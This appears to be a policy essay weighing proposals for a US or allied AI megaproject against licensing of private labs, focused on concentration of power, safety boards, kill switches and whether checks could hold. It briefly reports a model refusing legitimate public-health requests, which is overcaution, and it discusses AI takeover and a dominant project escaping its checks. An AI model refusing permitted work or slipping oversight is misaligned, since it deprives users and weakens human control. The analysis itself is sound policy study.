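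Schneier and Sanders offer a more moderate version of the argument. They want Congress to oversee the labs' research, as it oversees national laboratories, and local or regional utilities to run the data centres. This would disperse some of the power that nationalisation would concentrate. Bernie Sanders's bill also aims for democratic control, a goal that Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* praises "unreservedly".

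Some conservatives also think companies have too much say, at least over military AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, criticised the August ruling in favour of Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier the military depends on shouldn't control lawful uses of its product. Like Ackerman, Thayer wants elected officials to make those decisions, though the two would probably disagree about which officials.

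Ackerman's argument is weakest where it treats state control as control by the people. Public ownership could make the labs more accountable, because voters can remove a president but not Altman. However, the state has the power to arrest people, which Altman lacks, and if the project is classified, voters may know too little to judge it.

Ackerman's method would also weaken other checks. He wants socialists to use the growth in presidential power, and suggests that adding judges to the Supreme Court, or threatening to, might get it to abandon its 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. If that worked, the president would control frontier AI just after the courts had lost much of their power to restrain the presidency. A later president with very different aims would inherit both control of the AI and the weakened courts.

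### Whether it depends on who governs

In June, when Senator Sanders proposed public stakes, former White House AI adviser David Sacks gave the opposite warning from the right. He thought AI under central government control could be far worse than the limits on social media during the Covid pandemic. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that it would "curate reality" by rewriting history, enforcing ideological conformity and watching Americans on a huge scale. People might also have to behave in approved ways to get benefits from the many systems AI ran. He saw no point in beating China only to end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

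The two warnings are compatible. A company could use AI to curate reality just as a government could, and Ackerman fears that one will. But only a government can combine that with police powers and control over people's benefits.

Both men mostly warn about the other side. Sacks worried that the government would turn AI against conservatives, and Ackerman wants a government of the left to take it from reactionary billionaires. Many people's views on public ownership seem to depend on who would be in charge. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* conceded that many conservatives seemed interested in similar plans. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the government stakes in companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael Bloomberg,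 the billionaire former mayor of New York, also attacked government stakes that month.

A national project would outlast the current government, so that government's character matters less than it may seem. A project founded in 2027 that ran for 20 years would go through five presidential elections. If each election had an independent 10% chance of producing a president willing to abuse the project, the chance of at least one such president would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Supporters of a state project should therefore be willing to see their least favourite plausible candidate run it.

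The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, as a slave is unfree under a kind master. On this view, a state project that nobody could check would make citizens less free even if every president used it well.

The objection to a single state project is that its power would be unchecked, which doesn't rule out public ownership. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. These labs don't have a monopoly, so a Swiss citizen who distrusts the state's model can use another one. A government could build its own lab alongside private ones without gaining exclusive access to frontier AI.

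### An order to use AI against opponents

Suppose that a few months before an election, a president orders officials to run a frontier model on the tax, travel and phone records of protest organisers, critical journalists and the other party's donors to find grounds for investigating each person.

In 1972 President Richard Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the tax service, a list of hundreds of political opponents and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. Nixon needed Walters's cooperation because the thousands of human auditors worked for Walters. A president with an AI model capable of doing the auditors' work might need only someone willing to give it the tax files.

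The people who could refuse depend partly on who owns the labs:

| | Several private labs | One private lab | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the lab | Can refuse, but another lab may agree | Can refuse, and there is no replacement | Can refuse, until the president appoints someone else |
| Staff | Can resign, join a rival and speak out at some legal risk | Can resign, but have no other frontier lab to join | Can resign, but risk prosecution if they give details |
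| Model | May refuse, but officials can choose a more obedient one | May refuse unless officials force the lab to retrain it | May refuse until officials order a new version |
| Officials with the files | Can refuse | Can refuse | Can refuse |
| Targets | Can defend themselves with a rival's frontier model | Depend on the same lab | May have only older or foreign models |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, is the best evidence of how the first arrangement works. Defense Secretary Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said none of his many other suppliers had ever raised them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

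After Anthropic refused the government's demands, the Pentagon gave it a supply-chain label that the company says cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the appeals court declined to suspend the label because it thought the military's access to AI during an active conflict mattered more than financial harm to one company. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented when the court later upheld the label, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment, as Bot Mutiny reported.

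Having several private labs makes it easier for a determined president to find one that will provide a model. If each of five labs had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time, compared with 50% for a sole private lab.

But having several private labs helps in other ways. Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public and gave two courts a chance to examine the government's reasons. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. And if a president found a willing lab, opponents could use another lab's model to search for evidence of the operation or prepare their legal defence.

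A sole private lab could refuse the government more effectively, but its head would then have a veto over elected officials, which is what Thayer objects to. The president would also have a strong reason to pressure that one person. If the head of the lab secretly agreed, neither a refusal nor a competing lab would protect the public.

Contracts are a weak safeguard in either case. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A lab in that position might learn of the order only through news reports.

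"Lawful use" is also a flexible condition. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If the president's lawyers could show that the government had obtained each record legally, they might claim that a model could lawfully analyse all the records together, even to punish opponents.

A model trained to refuse illegitimate orders might be a better safeguard, because it would operate at the moment an order was given. But refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Governments therefore have good reasons to ask for models that refuse less, but it is hard to write an exception that helps disease researchers without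 also helping a president target political enemies.

In a state project, the president could order a model without refusals. A private lab can argue in court that it doesn't sell such a model, as Anthropic might have done if the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act. A government project would have no separate owner to make that argument. Its director could resign, but the president could keep appointing directors until one agreed. In October 1973, Nixon's attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the Justice Department's third-ranking official fired him that evening.

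The remaining checks would be officials, Congress and the courts. Officials with access to the records could still refuse an order under any arrangement, but only until AI systems managed the records too. Congress could investigate if someone told it about the order. The people targeted could sue, but in 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the journalists, lawyers and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government was watching them. Targets of a classified AI project would probably have the same difficulty.

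A state project would remove the lab's ability to refuse independently and much of the targets' ability to respond, but the officials who hold the files would be as free to refuse as before. Automating those officials' jobs would be at least as dangerous as the merger, and the government could do it with models from private labs.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether merging the Western labs would be good or bad, but they tentatively guess that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They think a merger would make a permanent dictatorship more likely, and would leave fewer people able to influence the future even if nobody staged a coup. They had not seen any plan with strong enough safeguards, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

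Given China's likely response, and the milder ways to limit racing and protect models, they doubt that the benefits would make up for this. But they name seven ways in which they could be wrong:

- **Security.** Perhaps only a single project could protect its models well enough.
- **Regulation.** Without a merger, governments might be very unlikely to control racing between Western labs.
- **China.** It might speed up less than the United States, for example because it lacks chips, so that the American lead grows.
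- **Design.** Someone might find reliable ways for a single project to sell access to advanced AI and prevent a coup.
- **Other risks.** An AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end civilisation, might be likely enough to outweigh the danger from concentrated power.
- **Realistic options.** A really good single project might be achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
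- **Inevitability.** A merger might happen anyway, in which case it would be better to work on making it a good one.

The doubt about regulation has become more serious after two more years without a legal limit on the pace of AI development. The case that centralisation is inevitable looks no stronger. Alarming incidents in 2026 didn't lead to a government takeover, and rising training costs needn't leave only one lab. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both still make money.

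Hadshar and Davidson's judgement about other risks may matter most. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimate. If a merger cut that risk by a quarter but added three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and both outcomes were equally bad, it would be worthwhile only if the original risk from misaligned AI were above 12%. If dictatorship were half as bad, the threshold would fall to 6%. Two people who agree about a merger's effects could therefore still disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much. If they are right, even someone very worried about misaligned AI would have little reason to accept the extra concentration of power.

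Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that the quality of an arrangement matters more than the number of labs in it. A single project could give unchecked power to a few people close to the president, or it could be open and accountable. Separate labs could face rules that prevent dangerous development, or poorly targeted rules that waste safety staff's time. They would rather improve the chances of a good version of either arrangement than push for a merger without knowing which version it would produce.

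## Designs meant to keep the benefits and limit the risks

Several people have proposed ways to slow the race without giving a few officials unchecked power. Their proposals fall into five types, which differ mainly in who can stop a training run, who gets to use the finished model, and what happens if a later government wants to drop the rules. As of December 2026, none of the five fully exists.

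### A state project with a safety board

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the government has already merged the labs and proposes seven safety features for the merged project. It would have fast channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, and its own auditors and risk monitors. A separate team would track foreign AI projects and plan for crises, and another would develop ways to verify treaties. A written plan would limit how much of the project's own research AI could take over.

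Most of the protection comes from the board. Its members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risk, and Congress would give them the legal power to forbid a training run. Technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough, at four points:

- before the main training run
- after it, before any further training
- before anyone uses the model inside the project, for instance to speed up research
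- before the model gets access to new systems, data or compute

A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. To keep the board from gathering too much power itself, Hastings-Woodhouse would limit it to questions of technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately by telling one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its assembly-line workers a similar power to stop production. A spy could misuse this power, so longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, but the board would decide when training resumed.

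Staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a danger list, and whenever effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The choice of factor would greatly affect how often growth in compute triggered a report. OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold. A hundredfold increase would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

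Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a board following this design's rules would have to stop the project, perhaps for years, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more capable than existing ones. A president who had founded the project to beat China would badly want a more flexible board. Hastings-Woodhouse also says little about who could use the finished models, and leaves concentration of power outside the proposal's scope.

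Some parts of these designs already exist in other fields. The State Department, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all have channels for staff dissent. One model for the AI board is the five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations. Congress hadn't abolished the board, but by October 2025 four of its five seats were empty, according to Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. GAO had warned that with only one member, the board would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings.

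### One project that trains and many companies that sell

Hadshar and Davidson, in a Forethought note, suggest a single project that does only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of training. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Officials would decide what to train, but customers could still choose between suppliers. The law could also restrict the project's right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media or lobby politicians.

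The protection from sharing models depends largely on how close the shared models must be to the best one. Forethought suggests limiting any leading project by making it sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, buyers are about a year behind. If AI speeds up research so much that effective compute grows tenfold a month, they are only about a month behind. A rule that let the project keep each model to itself for a year would protect people much less in the second case, because by the time the project shared a model, its best one would have used a trillion times more effective compute.

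The main technical problem is that labs now get much of a model's ability from the training that follows pre-training. If the companies do this later training, they can race each other at it and remove safeguards. The project would therefore have to do some of it too, to find out how dangerous the finished products might be. Belfield, who proposes a similar split within an allied project, compares it to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would monitor the licensed companies to prevent them from copying the model or giving it dangerous abilities.

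The companies would have a strong commercial reason to defend the sharing rule in court and in Congress. But a company that depended on the project for its only product might be afraid to criticise the project. As of late 2026, no American law requires a lab to share a near-frontier model with competitors, although many companies already build products on models that others trained.

### Private labs that need permission

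Hadshar and Davidson also suggest keeping several private labs but requiring them to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. The body would make only that decision, and the labs would still own their models and could sell them to whomever they liked.

To enforce this, inspectors need to find undeclared training runs. Belfield describes a method in which they send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a secret run. The inspectors learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If a secret run occupied 1% of the chips a company reported as idle, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one chip in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The method would miss runs on chips the company never reported.

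Congress could repeal the licensing law, and the labs would probably lobby for weaker rules. But each lab would want the licensing body to be strict with rival labs.

This design has been put into practice more than the others, but mostly for model releases. In August the White House finished the framework for its voluntary scheme to see models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials still hadn't published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the scheme a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

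Congress has several stronger proposals in front of it:

- **A Senate draft** would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators hadn't published a text.
- **A "kill switch" bill** would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
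- **The FRONTIER Act** would require independent audits and incident reports. The summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) doesn't mention approval of training.
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place.

The last of these is the closest to the design. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as a permit system in which the head of the agency would decide what counts as "advanced" and have complete access to the labs' data centres and computer systems. The bill would also ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include any system that matches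 or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale arguably meet that definition, so a court might have to decide what the ban covers. Wilkins wasn't sure that moderate Democrats would support the bill, even with their party about to control Congress.

### A project shared with allies

Belfield proposes a partnership led by the United States, with allied governments and private companies sharing the cost. It would start with one pilot model. If that went well, the partnership would use first claim on the newest chips to gradually absorb the private labs, without any government having to ban others from training.

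Washington would make the decisions, and the allies would mostly advise. Their main safeguard is that they can leave and take something valuable with them. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Belfield admits that a rival allied project without the United States would be a poor second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American military protection.

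Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the allies votes. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would invite others to join, including China. Votes would follow ownership:

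| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| Later members, and companies (which get no votes) | 23% |

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one. If all eight other founders supported it, together they would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required.

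Besides relying on votes, the proposal would place half the compute outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, for example by Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version of this method, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each country gets a different point elsewhere on the line. One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. With a more complicated curve, recovering the secret could take the points held by any six of the nine countries.

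Forethought's note is tentative, and its author has become more hesitant since first writing it, partly because they are now more hopeful that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

Countries could also build a project without the United States. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that they could probably train frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European version, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Member countries would keep control of it, and two independent expert boards would advise them.

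The obvious obstacle for middle powers is money. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI, and no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching that. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht thinks these countries are not set up to compete at the frontier at all, and notes that even xAI now rents compute to Anthropic.

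The allied design is still mostly a proposal. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* describes a meeting of about 30 people in Paris in May to plan a model that institutions in several countries would train together.

### Public agencies made from failed labs

Schneier and Sanders would wait for OpenAI and Anthropic to fail in the market and then split each into two parts. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory, under Congress. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres as they run water or electricity, and sell computing to everyone at regulated prices. These labs would decide how much to spend on training by weighing the cost against the public benefit. They would aim for useful AI rather than AGI, which Schneier and Sanders consider fanciful.

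Putting research and data centres under separate control could be a useful check, because a president who controlled the laboratory would still need computing power from bodies that answered to cities and states. But the labs rent so much of their computing power that their collapse would leave the government with few data centres to hand over to those bodies.

Schneier and Sanders want to pay staff on civil-service scales, which would normally drive the best researchers to other companies. A market crash might solve part of this problem, because the surviving labs might no longer afford much higher pay. The plan has no safety board and limits training only by cost and benefit, and future Congresses could change the agencies' aims through an ordinary budget.

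Some countries already run public AI labs, but the United States has only public supercomputing centres. The closest Washington has come to a public lab is discussing government shareholdings in AI companies. Even that lacked the support of the whole industry. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of a plan for labs to donate shares.

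### How the designs compare

If each design worked as intended, it would probably change the situation of December 2026 roughly like this ("better" means less racing, less false assurance, less concentrated power or more scrutiny):

| Design | Racing at home | Racing abroad | Outside scrutiny | False assurance | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project with a safety board | Much better | Worse | Worse | Mixed | Much worse |
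| Project that only trains and tests | Better | Worse | Mixed | Worse | Worse |
| Private labs that need permission | Better | Similar | Better | Mixed | Slightly worse |
| Allied project | Much better | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Worse |
| Agencies made from failed labs | Slightly better | Similar | Better | Worse | Slightly worse |

A state project or a complete allied project would have no domestic rival, although its teams might still compete with each other. A project that only trains and tests models would end the race to build bigger ones, but companies could still race to improve them afterwards. With licensing, no lab would fall behind by waiting for approval, but labs would still compete freely below the threshold. Turning OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies would leave Google, Meta and SpaceXAI racing.

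China would probably see either kind of American state project as an attempt to dominate it. Licensing would give China little new to fear. An allied project would be harder to use for a surprise attack, because several governments would know about it. But a coalition that controlled most of the world's chip supply would also have a longer lead. Agencies that had given up on AGI wouldn't alarm China much, though the remaining private labs still might.

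The public would see less of a classified state project, even if its board and auditors saw everything. Companies that received models from a training project could study the models but not how the project made them. A licensing body would have a legal right to the access that labs now give evaluators voluntarily, and rivals, courts and former employees could still scrutinise the labs. Several governments could look inside an allied project, but their citizens mostly couldn't. Schneier and Sanders want their agencies' models to be open, which would let the public see much more unless military work made the models secret.

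Each of these designs could give false assurance about safety. The training project's safety board would be separate from its managers, but both would serve the same government. The project's customers might also take its safety tests as approval of a product that a company had since altered. Licensing separates the safety judge from the operator, but a licence based on weak tests can still mislead people. Allied governments could check one another's judgement, or each could assume that another had done so. Schneier and Sanders don't propose a separate safety judge, so the agencies they propose would mostly judge themselves.

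A state project would put the only frontier models under one chain of command. The training project would also have a single chain of command for its models, but other companies would have models nearly as good. A licensing body could favour friendly labs but would have no models of its own. An allied project would share control among governments, with the United States well ahead of the rest. The agencies would give the president influence over two frontier labs, but not the others.

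Licensing does best on the five tests, partly because they don't cover two of its disadvantages. Separate labs can't pool their compute, and protecting several sets of model weights is harder than protecting one.

### Whether the checks would hold

The main objection to any design with a single project is that the project could become too powerful for its checks. The argument goes like this:

1. A project far ahead of everyone else would have the best tools for hacking, planning and persuasion, and eventually for using force.
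2. Boards, courts and legislatures need other people to carry out their decisions.
3. If those people depend on the project's AI, or AI has taken over their jobs, they can't enforce a decision against the project.
4. The checks would then last only as long as the people running the project wanted them to.

A president could also legally remove some of the checks much earlier. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the reasons the law required (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Congress can no longer give this protection to members of any multi-member agency that exercises executive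 power.

This is a serious problem for Hastings-Woodhouse's board, which she proposed nine months before the ruling. Forbidding a government training run is almost certainly an executive power, so the president could fire members who voted against one. Congress might still be able to protect an advisory board, but that board couldn't stop a training run. On the same day, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve keep her job for the time being, citing the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics. A new AI board would have no such tradition. A body that licensed private labs would have the same weakness, but the labs would still have separate owners if the president replaced its members.

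The best way to meet the objection is to keep other organisations strong enough to resist the leading project. Forethought proposes outside oversight of how that project trains and uses its models, cheap access for customers and the sale of slightly older weights to rivals. Hadshar and Davidson think that with these measures in place, the risk of one project gaining a decisive advantage could be very low.

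The sale of weights is probably the hardest of these measures to undo. The government could cut off customers' access in an afternoon, but it couldn't easily take back weights that five companies had already copied. How long those copies would protect anyone depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the companies are ten times behind in effective compute when the government stops sharing, and make no progress of their own. After three months, they would be 18 times behind if the project's effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 10,000 times behind if it grows tenfold a month. Sharing weights also gives thieves more places to steal from, and rivals that can train these models further may start racing again.

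Another design builds the checks into the hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that work only with a current licence, and chips that cannot join large clusters. If an ally or Congress held part of the key to the licence, firing the safety board wouldn't be enough to restart a training run. She would place this work in a national laboratory outside the secret project, so that foreign experts could help with it and check it. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together to test ways of measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions.

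None of this hardware is ready. RAND thought such chips were possible but might take several years, while one group of designers estimated that a more flexible version could be prototyped in about 18 months. The project would also have the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers could try to disable the controls. Splitting the weights among countries protects stored copies, but a model generally has to be decrypted to run, so splitting wouldn't stop a project from using a copy it had already loaded.

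Kill switches would let governments stop a running model, but a government could also use its switch by mistake or for political advantage. If each of nine governments had an independent 2% chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a given year would be 17% (1 − 0.98⁹). Forethought mentions a milder version in which each founder can destroy only the chips it owns. One government could then do less damage by mistake, but it couldn't stop the whole project.

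Outsiders also have leverage over a project because they control things it needs. Congress has to renew its funding, and allies can stop supplying the machines and chips for its next data centre. This leverage shrinks as the project accumulates chips, which is a good reason to forbid it from earning its own income.

Licensing private labs avoids deliberately creating one overwhelming project, but a single lab could still pull far ahead. The approval body could prevent this by making the leader wait until its competitors were closer. That would preserve a balance of power, but if the leader were the most careful lab, the rule would hold it back while more reckless labs caught up.
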